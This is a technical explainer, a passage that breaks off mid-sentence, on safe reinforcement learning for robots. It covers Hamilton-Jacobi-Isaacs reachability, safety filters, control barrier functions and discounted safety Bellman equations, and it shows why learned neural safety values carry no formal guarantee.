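# Safe reinforcement learning with neural value functions: why learned safety values carry no guarantee, and how reachability-based adversarial actor-critic methods try to supply one

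## The safety problem and the terms it needs

Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to train a controller by trial and error while keeping the machine it controls out of conditions its designers have ruled out, such as a collision or a fall. It draws on two older fields. Robust optimal control can guarantee that a machine will avoid failure under any disturbance from its surroundings within stated limits, but only for machines simple enough to describe with a handful of numbers. Deep reinforcement learning trains neural networks on simulated or real experience and can be used on far more complicated machines, but it proves nothing about them. A neural safety value function is a network that takes in the machine's current condition and estimates how far from failure a good controller could keep it. It is an attempt to combine the guarantees of robust optimal control with deep reinforcement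 learning's ability to handle complicated machines.

### One car and one wall

A car drives straight towards a wall and must not hit it. Its distance from the wall and its speed together make up the state, written x: whatever one needs to know now to predict what can happen next. Ten times a second the controller picks an input u, here an acceleration between −5 m/s² (full braking) and +3 m/s². The car does not obey exactly. Worn brakes, a slope or a tailwind change the acceleration by some amount d, the disturbance, which nobody knows in advance. The engineers know only a bound on it, say 1 m/s² in either direction, and D stands for the set of values within that bound. State, control and disturbance determine the next state:

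xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, dₜ)

In *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) use the disturbance to account for errors in the model f as well as for effects such as weather. A crude model is therefore acceptable as long as D is wide enough to cover what the model leaves out.

The failure set F contains the states the car must never enter, in this case every state with a negative distance to the wall. A safety margin g(x) is a continuous function that is negative exactly when x is in F. For the car, g(x) can be the distance to the wall.

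The safe set contains the states from which some controller can avoid failure forever against every disturbance in D. It excludes some states where nothing has failed yet. A car 10 m from the wall at 20 m/s has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. Full braking from that speed takes about 40 m, or 50 m if the disturbance works against the brakes the whole way. A car 45 m from the wall at that speed is therefore also outside the safe set, because whether it stops in time depends on the disturbance.

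Finding a small set of safe states is easy, since a parked car stays safe by never moving. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp because they could not secure a safe merge onto a moderately busy highway. Engineers want the largest safe set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that no policy can stay safe forever from a state outside that set. If one could, adding every state it visits would produce a larger safe set, which is a contradiction.

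### One controller against every disturbance

A policy is a rule that assigns an input to each state. With π_u for the controller's policy and π_d for the disturbance's, the safe set is

{ x : there is a π_u such that, for every π_d and every time t ≥ 0, xₜ is not in F }

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023) call the order of "there is" and "for every" crucial in *ISAACS*, the paper that introduced a method for training a controller against a learned adversary. The wall example doesn't show why, because full braking is the best response to any disturbance. Suppose a post stands directly ahead and the car must pass at least 1.2 m to one side of it. In the time left, steering can move the car 1 m left or right, and a gust then pushes it another 0.5 m either way. If the controller knew the gust beforehand, it could steer the same way and pass 1.5 m to the side of the post, so for every gust there is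 a controller that works. But if the controller must commit first and the gust opposes it, the car ends up only 0.5 m off the centre line and hits the post, whichever side the controller chose. No single controller works against all gusts, so the state is unsafe. The definition deliberately lets the disturbance be chosen after the controller, because a real controller can't see the gust in advance.

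The safety value function V(x) attaches a number to this contest. It is the smallest margin the best controller can maintain from x onwards against the worst disturbance:

V(x) = max over π_u, min over π_d, of the smallest g(xₜ) along the way

A value of zero or more means x is safe. At 20 m/s and 60 m from the wall, V is about 10 m, which is the gap left after the worst possible stop. At the same speed from 45 m, V is about −5 m. V can be computed because it satisfies a recursion called the Isaacs equation.

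The set D specifies which disturbances can occur, but not how likely they are. A probabilistic version of the problem would assume a distribution over d and require the chance of ever failing to stay below some small δ. Hsu and colleagues, in their review, consider that reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner but much less so for a car on the road, where the dangerous events are mostly rare ones that a statistical assessment misses. The robust version also has a weakness, because its guarantee depends on the choice of D. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, treat D and the model together as the system's operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which the system is supposed to work. If ice cuts the car's braking by 3 m/s² and D allowed for only 1 m/s², the car has left that domain and the proof no longer applies.

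### The safety filter

A car that only avoids walls is of little use. In practice, a task policy drives the car without accounting for safety, and a fallback policy is designed only to keep it out of F. A safety filter between these policies and the motors monitors the task policy's proposed actions and changes or replaces them when necessary.

With V in hand the filter can be very permissive. The least-restrictive rule is

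apply the task policy's input if V(x) ≥ ε; otherwise apply the fallback policy's input

where ε is a small threshold, zero or slightly above, that in the ISAACS paper allows for numerical error and control delay. The task policy keeps full freedom until the last safe moment. If the filter works, the car stays safe under any task policy at all, including one that steers for the wall, provided that it starts in the safe set. Engineers can therefore build the filter without knowing the task and change the task policy without redoing the safety analysis.

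The threshold ε must be large enough to cover how far the value can fall between checks, because the rule tests the current state and the car moves before the next check. At 20 m/s, a tenth of a second of hard acceleration, with the disturbance adding to it, reduces the toy car's value by about 4 m. With ε at half a metre, the car could therefore pass one check and be unable to avoid failure by the next. Oh and colleagues avoid this by letting the task input through only if V would still be at least zero in the next state, for every disturbance in D. That version needs no cushion when V is exact, but it requires a way to predict which states the input could lead to.

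Switching makes the motion jerky when the task policy keeps pushing towards the boundary, because the filter repeatedly overrides it there. Some filters blend the two inputs instead. The car filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) monitors the room that would be left if the car started braking now, and below a threshold it mixes the policy's command with a braking command at a fixed ratio. The plain switch is still used in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026), where a walking robot switches to its fallback policy whenever the value of the proposed velocity command drops below a threshold. That value comes from a trained network, but the argument that the filter works assumed the true V.

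### Enough reinforcement learning to follow the rest

Reinforcement learning starts from a somewhat different problem. After each step the machine receives a number, the reward r, and the aim is a policy that collects as much of it as possible. In the standard setting, which Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, lay out in their survey, the value function of a policy is the reward it can expect from a given state onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

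V(x) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and keeps the infinite sum of rewards finite. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts 37% as much as an immediate one.

The best achievable value satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(x) = max over u of the expected value of [ r(x, u) + γV(x′) ]

where x′ is the next state. In words, the value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the best input leads. To solve it, one can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side again and again. Each pass shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, so the guesses converge, as long as a table can hold a value for every state.

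A safety value is a minimum over time rather than a sum, because a run with 199 safe steps and one collision is a failure even if its total is high. The Bellman equation for rewards therefore has to be changed before it can be used for safety, and *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) still describes the connection between the two fields as "not immediate".

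For large problems, neural networks replace the table. A critic Q(x, u) estimates the value of applying input u in state x and following the current policy afterwards. An actor is the policy, a network that maps a state to an input. Algorithms need an actor when inputs are continuous, such as steering angles, because they cannot evaluate Q at infinitely many inputs to find the maximum.

Most of the methods that follow build on soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, introduced and then refined in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018). Its training loop runs as follows. The actor draws an input at random from its current distribution, the simulator returns a reward and a next state, and the algorithm stores this transition in a replay buffer. It then draws a batch of stored transitions, many of them produced by older versions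 of the actor, and computes for each a target:

y = r + γ[ Q(x′, u′) − α log π(u′ | x′) ]

with u′ drawn from the current actor π. One gradient step moves the critic's estimate Q(x, u) towards y, and another moves the actor towards inputs that the critic rates highly.

Reusing old transitions greatly reduces the amount of new experience needed, but combined with neural networks it also makes training unstable. This is partly because y contains the critic's own estimate, so every update to the critic also changes its target. SAC therefore computes y with a target network, a copy of the critic whose weights follow the original slowly. It also trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because an actor trained to maximize a single critic's estimates tends to choose actions that the critic overestimates.

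The word "soft" refers to the term with α. −log π(u′ | x′) is large when the actor rarely picks u′ in state x′, and its average is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random the policy is. SAC rewards this randomness, so the actor keeps trying both ways around an obstacle when they look equally good. The temperature α sets how much randomness counts relative to reward, and as α goes to zero, the problem becomes the ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

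Haarnoja and colleagues prove that an idealised form of SAC converges to the best policy in its class. The proof needs a finite set of inputs, a table of values and exact steps. SAC has none of these in practice, so the evidence for it is how well it performs. In one experiment, a small four-legged robot learned to walk from about two hours of real-world training on flat ground, then managed a slope, a row of wooden blocks and a flight of steps without having trained on them. *CrossSafe*, a 2026 paper on filters meant to transfer between robot bodies, cites SAC as the example of how to train a safety critic when inputs are continuous.

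### What counts as a guarantee

V can be computed exactly only for systems with up to about six continuous state variables, according to both the safety-filter review and the survey by Ganai and colleagues. A simulated quadruped of the kind Oh and colleagues use has 36. Safety values can be learned for much larger systems, such as the benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026). But a filter built on a neural critic comes "with no guarantees", according to the safety-filter review.

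In robust control, a guarantee is a proof that the machine stays out of F for a stated length of time, from every starting state in a stated set and under every sequence of disturbances in D. That time can be infinite or a finite number of steps. The length matters because a proof covering half a second is of little use for a car that needs five seconds to stop.

A safe rate, by contrast, is the share of test runs that ended without failure. Oh and colleagues ran their quadruped 50 times in each of three setups, against a disturbance policy trained to bring it down. Without a filter, 16% of the runs were safe. A least-restrictive filter with a learned value raised that to 38%, far below what the same rule guarantees with the true V, and their own smoother filter reached 100%. Although this is a strong result, 50 safe runs out of 50 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of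 nearly 6% under the same test conditions. The disturbance was also only the worst that one training run had found.

A perfect score in experiments does not show that a safety filter has a guarantee. In the ISAACS paper's race-car experiment, filtering on the sign of the learned value kept 94% of runs safe, and raising the threshold to 0.05 brought that to 100%. A different filter, which checks the fallback policy against all of D before letting an input through, also kept 100% of runs safe, but it is the only one backed by a theorem.

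A learned value can be badly wrong away from the tested states. Feng and colleagues trained several methods on a 13-dimensional problem in which a quadrotor has to fly through a gate, and compared the share of states each method classified as safe with the share they could verify by sampling. Verification required a violation rate of at most 1%, established with very high confidence, which is weaker than a guarantee. The value function trained with ISAACS classified about 68% of states as safe, and they could verify none of them. Their own method classified 3.7% as safe, and they could verify nearly all of those. They ran ISAACS themselves, using its official code and what they describe as careful tuning, so another team might get better results from it. But tuning is unlikely to explain so large a gap, because most of the random starting states in this problem lead to failure whatever the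 controller does.

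## Solving the safety game exactly, and where this stops working

The standard way to compute V is Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability, which treats safety as a game between the controller and an imaginary opponent who picks the disturbance. Rufus Isaacs worked out the theory of such games in the 1950s. For a machine with a few state variables, the method finds the safe set almost exactly, but each added variable multiplies the computation required.

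### The Isaacs equation

Whether a trajectory ever enters F is a yes-or-no matter, which makes it awkward to compute with: a car that stops 1 cm short of the wall and one that stops 50 m short get the same answer. Hsu and colleagues therefore follow Isaacs and replace the answer with a payoff, the smallest margin along the trajectory:

J(x) = min over t ≥ 0 of g(xₜ)

J is negative exactly when the trajectory enters F, so we can still answer the original question from its sign. V(x) is the payoff when both sides play optimally.

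To turn this into a recursion, cut the trajectory after its first step. The smallest margin over the whole trajectory is either the margin now, g(x), or the smallest margin from the next state onwards, whichever is lower. If both sides play their best from the next state on, that second number is V(f(x, u, d)). Only the first step is left to decide, and there the controller picks u and the opponent then picks d:

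V(x) = max over u, min over d, of min{ g(x), V(f(x, u, d)) }

This is the Isaacs equation. It takes the lower of the current safety margin and the future value, whereas the Bellman equation for rewards adds the current reward to the future value. The Isaacs equation has no discount factor, though the version for neural networks adds one.

The equation can have more than one solution. If the margin never drops below −10, for example, the constant function V = −10 also satisfies it. The true V is the largest solution, and we reach it by starting from V = g and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. After k passes, the result is the largest margin the controller can guarantee throughout the next k steps, which never rises as k grows.

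### Why the disturbance moves second

In the equation, the minimum over d is inside the maximum over u, so the opponent chooses d after seeing the controller's input. For the car facing the post, this order gives a payoff of 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7 m. The reverse order would give 1.5 − 1.2 = +0.3 m, so a solver that used it would label a losing state safe.

Real wind doesn't react to steering, but the opponent is allowed to, because a controller that survives an opponent who reacts will also survive a gust that doesn't. Oh and colleagues call this an "informational advantage." The opponent can react to how the car is steering now but not to how it will steer a second later. For continuous time, where there are no separate turns, Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) state this restriction in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*: if two control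 signals agree up to time t, the opponent's responses to them must also agree up to time t.

### Why the exact value keeps the system safe

Suppose V(x) ≥ 0 and the controller applies the input that attains the maximum in the Isaacs equation. Then for every d in D,

min{ g(x), V(x′) } ≥ V(x) ≥ 0

where x′ is the next state. The margin is not negative now, and the next state again has a value of at least zero. The same reasoning applies at x′, then at the state after it, and so on without end, so the system never enters F. The same argument justifies the filter that checks V at the next state, because the fallback policy can take over from any state where V is at least zero.

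The argument holds only if V is exact. If a computed value satisfies the equation only to within 1 cm at each state, the value can drop by 1 cm at every step. At ten steps a second, a car could lose 2 m of margin in 20 seconds.

### A car with unreliable brakes

Take a car that can brake at up to 4 m/s² and a disturbance that can remove 1 m/s² of that. The state consists of the distance p to the wall and the speed v. The controller's best play is to brake fully and the opponent's is to weaken the brakes all the way to standstill, which leaves 3 m/s². The car then needs v²/(2 × 3) metres to stop, so

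V(p, v) = p − v²/6

At 6 m/s the car needs 6 m to stop in the worst case. The nominal model, which assumes no disturbance, gives the value p − v²/8 and a stopping distance of 4.5 m. At 5 m from the wall, the robust value is −1 but the nominal value is +0.5, so a filter built on the nominal value lets the task policy continue. If the brakes are weak, even full braking from 5 m away leaves the car hitting the wall at about 2.4 m/s.

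At this speed, every distance from 4.5 m up to 6 m is false-safe under the nominal model. The band widens with the square of the speed, so at 12 m/s it runs from 18 m to 24 m.

The formula agrees with the Isaacs equation. In a short time Δt the car travels vΔt, and braking at 3 m/s² shortens the remaining stopping distance by the same amount, so V stays constant when both sides play their best. When one side plays worse, V changes in the other's favour. At 6 m/s, a tenth of a second of full braking with healthy brakes raises V by about 0.2 m, and the same time spent coasting lowers it by 0.6 m.

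### Solving on a grid

Few machines have a formula like this, so engineers compute V numerically. They cover the relevant range of states with a grid and store one value per grid point, starting with V = g. They then sweep through the grid. At each point, they find the best u against the worst d, estimate V at the resulting next state by interpolating between neighbouring grid points, and store the lower of that estimate and g. They repeat the sweep until the values stop changing.

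Most reachability software solves the continuous-time form of the equation, in which the next state is only an instant away. *OptimizedDP* (Bui, Giovanis and colleagues, 2022) describes such a solver. At each point, it estimates the slope ∇V from the neighbouring values. It then chooses the u that maximizes ∇V · f(x, u, d), the rate at which V changes along the motion, against the worst d, and moves the stored value a short step back in time. To compute a safety value, a solver must also keep each stored value from rising, because a later recovery cannot undo a failure.

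The error vanishes as the grid gets finer, but any real grid is finite. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, ran two solvers on the same four-dimensional pursuit problem and found that, with default settings, one solver's set of losing states was about 7% smaller than the other's. They traced the gap to two numerical choices, including how each solver extends V past the edge of the grid. After they matched both choices, the sets agreed to within 0.6%. So even a grid solution deserves some caution near the boundary of the safe set, especially at coarse resolution.

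The greater obstacle is the number of grid points. Hsu and colleagues computed a reference solution for their race car, which has five state variables. It holds about 91 million values and takes 0.7 GB, which works out at roughly 39 points per dimension. At the same resolution:

| State variables | Values to store | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91 million | 0.7 GB |
| 6 | 3.5 billion | 28 GB |
| 36 | about 2 × 10⁵⁷ | about 10⁴⁹ GB |

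The last row has roughly as many values as the Sun has atoms. Coarsening the grid to two points per dimension would still leave 69 billion values for the 36-variable quadruped, and the grid would miss any obstacle that lies between the points. This exponential growth in the number of values as dimensions are added is known as the curse of dimensionality.

Bui and colleagues put the practical limit at six dimensions on a personal computer with 32 GB of memory. Their six-dimensional example, an underwater vehicle pushed about by waves, took 24 hours with only 25 grid points per dimension. A five-dimensional problem with 40 points per dimension took seconds. The two problems differ in more than size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sixth dimension, but it gives an idea of how abruptly the method becomes impractical.

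### How far exact solvers reach in 2026

Graphics processors have since made small problems very fast to solve. Weekly and Bayen's solver computes a three-dimensional pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds with 51 grid points per dimension, and a four-dimensional one in 16 milliseconds with 31. That is fast enough to recompute V while the robot is moving, so a car that detects ice could update its braking limit and the set D instead of relying on a table computed before the trip. Weekly and Bayen have not yet tested this on a robot. Their closed-loop demonstration dispatches simulated drones to wildfires, and they leave a comparison of safety filters to future work.

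Despite this speed, computation time grows quickly with finer grids and more dimensions. Refining the four-dimensional grid from 31 to 51 points per dimension gives about 7 times as many points but takes over 13 times as long, largely because a finer grid also needs shorter time steps. With 31 points per dimension and the same time per point, a fifth variable would increase the 16 milliseconds to about half a second, and a sixth would increase it to about 16 seconds. Weekly and Bayen say that other tools remain the right choice above four dimensions.

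One way past the limit is to split the system into parts small enough for a grid. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition* (2016) shows that this can recover the full set without error when no part's evolution depends on variables found only in other parts. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) shows that with disturbances, the rebuilt set is in general only approximate. The approximation is conservative, so a state outside the rebuilt unsafe set can still avoid failure.

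Where the parts do depend on each other, *Guaranteed-Safe Approximate Reachability via State Dependency-Based Decomposition* (2019) lets the opponent choose the variables missing from each part. For a part that lacks the car's speed, for instance, the method assumes that the opponent sets the speed within known bounds. For a five-dimensional car with k grid points per dimension, this reduces the computation from the order of k⁵ to k⁴ or less. However, the method marks some safe states as unsafe, because it lets the opponent change the speed more abruptly than a real car could.

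Some systems split far better. *Solving nonconvex Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equations with PINN-based policy iteration* (2025) separates an equation in 2N + 1 variables exactly into N equations of three variables each, so a 21-dimensional problem becomes ten three-dimensional ones. This requires one leading variable that influences N pairs of other variables but is unaffected by them, and a cost function that is a sum over the pairs. A quadruped doesn't have this structure because its legs all push on the same body.

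Other methods avoid the grid. The overview *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) explains that, for linear systems, the Hopf formula turns the value at a single state into an optimization problem that a computer can solve without computing the value at other states. Weekly and Bayen describe newer variants for nonlinear systems, which bound the error of a linear approximation and treat that error as an extra disturbance controlled by the opponent. These variants keep a guarantee in high dimensions, but a poor linear approximation makes the opponent more powerful and the safe set smaller.

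Decomposition can also apply to the task instead of the state. *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert, 2026) breaks up tasks such as visiting several targets in any order while obeying constraints. Many such results fail once there is a disturbance, and this one holds only under a monotonicity assumption. Each simpler task must still be solved over the full state, so the number of variables stays the same.

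### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions are the other rigorous route, and they need no grid. An engineer proposes a function h whose non-negative region lies entirely outside F, then proves that the controller can always keep the system inside that region. With a disturbance, the condition in the form Oh and colleagues give is that at every state in the region some allowed input u satisfies, for every d in D,

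rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(h) = h, for example, h can fall no faster than 2 m/s when it is 2 m, no faster than 0.1 m/s when it is 0.1 m, and not at all when it is zero. The system can therefore approach the edge of the region but never cross it. At runtime, the filter applies the input that meets the condition and differs least from the task policy's, so it intervenes gradually, unlike the least-restrictive filter, which switches abruptly.

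Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, distinguishes candidate barrier functions, which only have the right region, from valid ones, for which someone has also proved that the condition holds under the machine's real input limits. Without that proof, claiming a guarantee means assuming that a safe controller exists and then concluding that the system is safe. Kim points out that, by this reasoning, a vehicle touching a wall and moving into it at the speed of light would count as safe.

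In the braking-car example, whether a candidate function is valid depends on the limits of the brakes. The simplest candidate, h = p, fails because its rate of change is −v whatever the brakes are doing at that instant. The nominal function p − v²/8 is valid if the brakes always deliver 4 m/s². It is not valid with the disturbance, because on the edge of its region h falls at a rate of v/4 even under full braking. No permitted input then meets the condition, so the filter's optimization has no solution and the guarantee is void. The robust function p − v²/6 remains valid with the disturbance.

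Finding a valid h is hard when no convenient formula is available. Hsu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there were no systematic methods for constructing one, so engineers often had to design h by hand for each system. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) still calls checking a candidate "notoriously challenging" when systems are nonlinear and input limits are tight. Published demonstrations can hide this difficulty. Kim notes that some use robots whose velocity the controller sets directly, such as slow arms and idealized point robots. These can stop at once, so even a crude distance rule keeps them from hitting a fixed obstacle. Success on them is weak evidence that a method will work on a car or a walking robot, which carry momentum.

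The backup set method is a partial remedy. It starts with a small set of states and a simple backup controller that provably keeps the system inside that set, then adds every state from which the controller can return to the set within T seconds without breaking a constraint on the way. Engineers have usually chosen the set and the controller by physical intuition, sometimes without checking them. *Braking within Barriers* (Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar, 2025) derives both by a fixed procedure for a car braking on a road that is icy on one side only. On such a road, braking each wheel as hard as its grip allows can spin the car, while braking both sides equally lengthens the stop. The procedure assumes that the driver's steering changes slowly.

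The enlarged set may still leave out states that a better backup controller could save. Barrier functions tend to be conservative for other reasons too. Many robust versions subtract an upper bound on the disturbance's effect instead of computing its true worst effect at each state, so they often recover less than the full safe set, as Oh and colleagues point out. The choice of α also matters. According to Kim, a steep α lets the robot approach obstacles quickly but may then require more braking than it has, while a shallow α is easier to satisfy but can keep the robot away from obstacles that it could pass safely.

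The least conservative barrier function is V itself. Oh and colleagues prove this in discrete time, where the barrier condition becomes V(x′) ≥ β(V(x)) for an increasing function β with β(0) = 0 and β(r) ≤ r. The Isaacs equation guarantees that the fallback policy always achieves V(x′) ≥ V(x), which satisfies the condition because β(V(x)) ≤ V(x). No valid barrier function can cover more states, because it covers only states from which a controller can keep the system safe forever, and V already marks all of those as safe. Nobody can compute V for their 36-variable quadruped, so Oh and colleagues train a critic to approximate it.

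## Turning the safety game into something a network can learn

When rewards are ordinary and values are stored in a table, repeated updates converge because the Bellman equation has one solution and every full pass brings the estimates closer to it. The Isaacs equation has neither property. Most reinforcement learning methods for safety values therefore modify the equation with a discount factor, which makes learning possible but shifts the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

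### Why the undiscounted equation cannot be learned directly

Leave the disturbance out for the moment. The equation is then

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(x′) }

An update rule is a contraction if it multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most a fixed factor below 1. This rule is not a contraction, because every constant at or below the lowest margin solves the equation, as does the true V. If the lowest margin is −10, constant guesses of −10 and −20 stay 10 apart however often we apply the rule.

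A network can start from V = g, as a grid solver does, but this protects it only until training errors push some of its estimates too low, because the equation cannot raise them again. Suppose a broken-down car sits 5 m from the wall. Its next state is its current state, so the equation becomes V = min{5, V}, which every number up to 5 satisfies. One update lowers an estimate of 9 to 5, but an estimate of −2 produces a target of −2, so more training will not correct it.

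### The discounted safety Bellman equation

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by mixing in some of the current margin at every step:

V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u of V(x′) }

with γ between 0 and 1. Write B[V] for the right-hand side. To show that B is a contraction, take any two functions V and W. The (1 − γ)g terms cancel, and neither taking a minimum with the same g nor maximizing over the same inputs can increase the distance between two functions, so

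|B[V](x) − B[W](x)| ≤ γ |max over u of V(x′) − max over u of W(x′)|
≤ γ × (the largest difference between V and W at any state)

The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting guess. For the broken-down car with γ = 0.9, the solution is 5. An initial estimate of −2 becomes 0.5 − 1.8 = −1.3 after one update, which reduces the error from 7 to 6.3. Further updates bring the estimate closer and closer to 5.

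The proof also holds with a disturbance, because taking a minimum over d inside the maximum over u cannot increase the distance either. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the equation in this form and also includes random dynamics.

One can read γ as the chance that the episode continues after each step. With probability 1 − γ the episode ends and the payoff is the current margin. Otherwise it continues, and the payoff is the lower of the current margin and the next state's value. If the margin only shrinks, V(x) is exactly the average of the smallest margin over episodes of random length. The episodes last 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

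For a critic that rates inputs as well as states, the target becomes

y = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) }

An algorithm needs only a stored transition and the margin at that transition's first state to compute y. Existing reinforcement learning code can therefore keep its replay buffer and target network, and only the formula for y has to change.

Fisac and colleagues compared safety values learned this way with analytic and numerical solutions on small problems. They then learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, three times the practical limit for grids, so they could not check these results against a grid solution. According to the survey by Ganai and colleagues, the method needed no model of the dynamics but considered no disturbance, which left the adversary to later work.

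*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) still builds on the same discounted operator, applying it to cars. But *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes the 2019 method for inserting discounting "ad hoc". That method's solution is the value of a different problem, in which the episode may end before the failure occurs.

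### What discounting costs

Suppose a machine has a margin of +1 now and will fail in k steps whatever it does, at a margin of −1. The true value is −1. One step before the failure, the discounted value is (1 − γ) − γ = 1 − 2γ. Two steps before, it is (1 − γ) + γ(1 − 2γ) = 1 − 2γ², and k steps before it is

V = 1 − 2γᵏ

This becomes positive once γᵏ falls below one half. The equation therefore classifies the doomed state as safe from k = 7 onwards at γ = 0.9, and from k = 69 onwards at γ = 0.99. At ten decisions a second, it misses failures more than about 0.7 seconds away in the first case and 7 seconds away in the second.

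The thresholds also depend on how engineers scale the margin g. If g is +10 until it drops to −1 at failure, the value k steps before failure is 10 − 11γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, this is already positive ten steps before failure, so the state looks safe. Capping g at a small positive number reduces this effect without changing the true safe set.

The car with unreliable brakes, travelling at 6 m/s and 5 m from the wall, has a true value of −1 m. With ten time steps per second, the discounted value is about +1.9 m for γ = 0.9, which wrongly marks the state as safe, and about −0.6 m for γ = 0.99.

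Discounting always biases the value upward. Substituting the true V into the right-hand side of the discounted equation gives (1 − γ)g + γV, because min{g, max over u of V(x′)} equals V. This is at least V, since the smallest future margin can't exceed the current one. A higher guess never produces a lower result, so further updates never lower the value as it converges to the discounted solution. That solution is therefore at least V everywhere, and the claimed safe set contains the whole true safe set and usually some doomed states too. Discounting alone never produces false-unsafe states, but it usually produces false-safe ones, which are the worse kind of error for a safety filter.

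### Raising γ during training

The discounted solution approaches the true V as γ approaches 1, but starting training with γ close to 1 is slow because each full pass multiplies the error by γ. Reducing an error a hundredfold takes 44 passes at γ = 0.9, 459 at γ = 0.99 and about 46,000 at γ = 0.9999.

The usual compromise is to start with a low γ and raise it during training. The network quickly learns which states are about to fail, and as γ grows it learns to predict failures further ahead. By the time the contraction is weak, the estimates should already be close to the right solution and far from the false ones. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) list the discount factor, replay buffer size and network architecture as the three most crucial settings. When they started with γ as high as 0.99, convergence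 became extremely slow and the network did not learn the value function well. One of their schedules starts γ at 0.8 and halves its distance to 1 after every twentieth of the training run, up to 0.999999.

Convergence theorems for Q-learning with the discounted equation assume a table of values, a fixed γ, finitely many states and inputs, and unlimited exploration. They do not apply to a neural network, whose approximation errors can also cause it to rate unsafe states as safe.

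### Reaching a target as well as avoiding failure

Hsu and colleagues extended the method to tasks in which the machine must reach a target and avoid the failure set until it gets there. Let ℓ(x) be a second margin that is zero or more exactly when x is in the target. The value function then satisfies

V(x) = min{ g(x), max{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(x′) } }

The inner maximum gives the controller a choice between counting the target as reached now and continuing to a better state. The outer minimum makes any failure on the way final. Discounting works as before, except that an episode that ends now pays min{ℓ(x), g(x)}:

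V(x) = (1 − γ) min{ ℓ(x), g(x) } + γ min{ g(x), max{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(x′) } }

This reverses the bias. An episode that ends before the machine reaches its target counts as a failure, so a chance of ending early lowers the value. If the machine can safely reach the target in k steps, with ℓ at −1 until then and +1 on arrival, the discounted value is 2γᵏ − 1. At γ = 0.9, this is negative for states seven or more steps from the target, so they are classed as unable to reach it safely even though they can. Hsu and colleagues prove that for every γ, the set of states classed as able to reach the target safely lies inside the true set and grows towards it as γ rises.

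This doesn't remove the bias of the safety-only equation because, as Hirsch and colleagues point out, a task that only requires avoiding failure can't always be written as a reach-avoid task. Engineers can choose a target where the machine is known to stay safe forever, such as standstill for a car facing a fixed wall. But the result then leaves out states from which the car could stay safe only by continuing to move.

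Hsu and colleagues first compared their equation with ordinary rewards on a particle that drifts steadily upwards and can only steer left or right. The ordinary version, which rewarded reaching the target and penalised collisions, found a decent set only when the penalty was well chosen, and even then the particle often passed close to obstacles. With two thin obstacles, it failed to steer the particle around them from starting points in the central region below. The reach-avoid version handled nearly all of these starting points correctly and had no penalty to tune.

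Their larger tests show that the theorem's one-sidedness mostly does not carry over to a network. The false-success rate counts states where the critic predicted success but its own policy failed. It was 6.6% for a three-dimensional, constant-speed car with a high turning rate and 7.9% for one with a low turning rate. It rose to 20% for a six-dimensional lunar lander and 23.3% for a six-dimensional game in which one car tries to reach a target before another catches it.

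They also tested how well the learned defender played in that game. They took 500 starting states from which the attacker had beaten it, then searched through up to 59,049 sequences of defender moves from each. In 33% of these states, at least one sequence stopped the attacker. A policy that wins against a learned opponent may therefore still lose often against a better one.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts safe arrival differently. In the deterministic case, its value is βᵏ, where β is the discount factor, if the machine first reaches a base set after k steps without breaking a constraint on the way, and zero otherwise. For a fixed policy, discounting does not change which states have positive value, so the claimed set is neither too large nor too small. However, late arrivals have very small values. At β = 0.99, an arrival after 500 steps has a value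 of 0.0066, which a network's output can easily be too inaccurate to distinguish from zero.

### Learning from several steps at once

One-step targets carry news of a failure backwards slowly. If a robot falls 100 steps after a push, the first update can inform only the state just before the fall, and the warning then has to pass through 99 more updates, each of which uses an imperfect estimate. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, use longer stretches of recorded motion instead. For each stored state they draw a random number of steps n and compute

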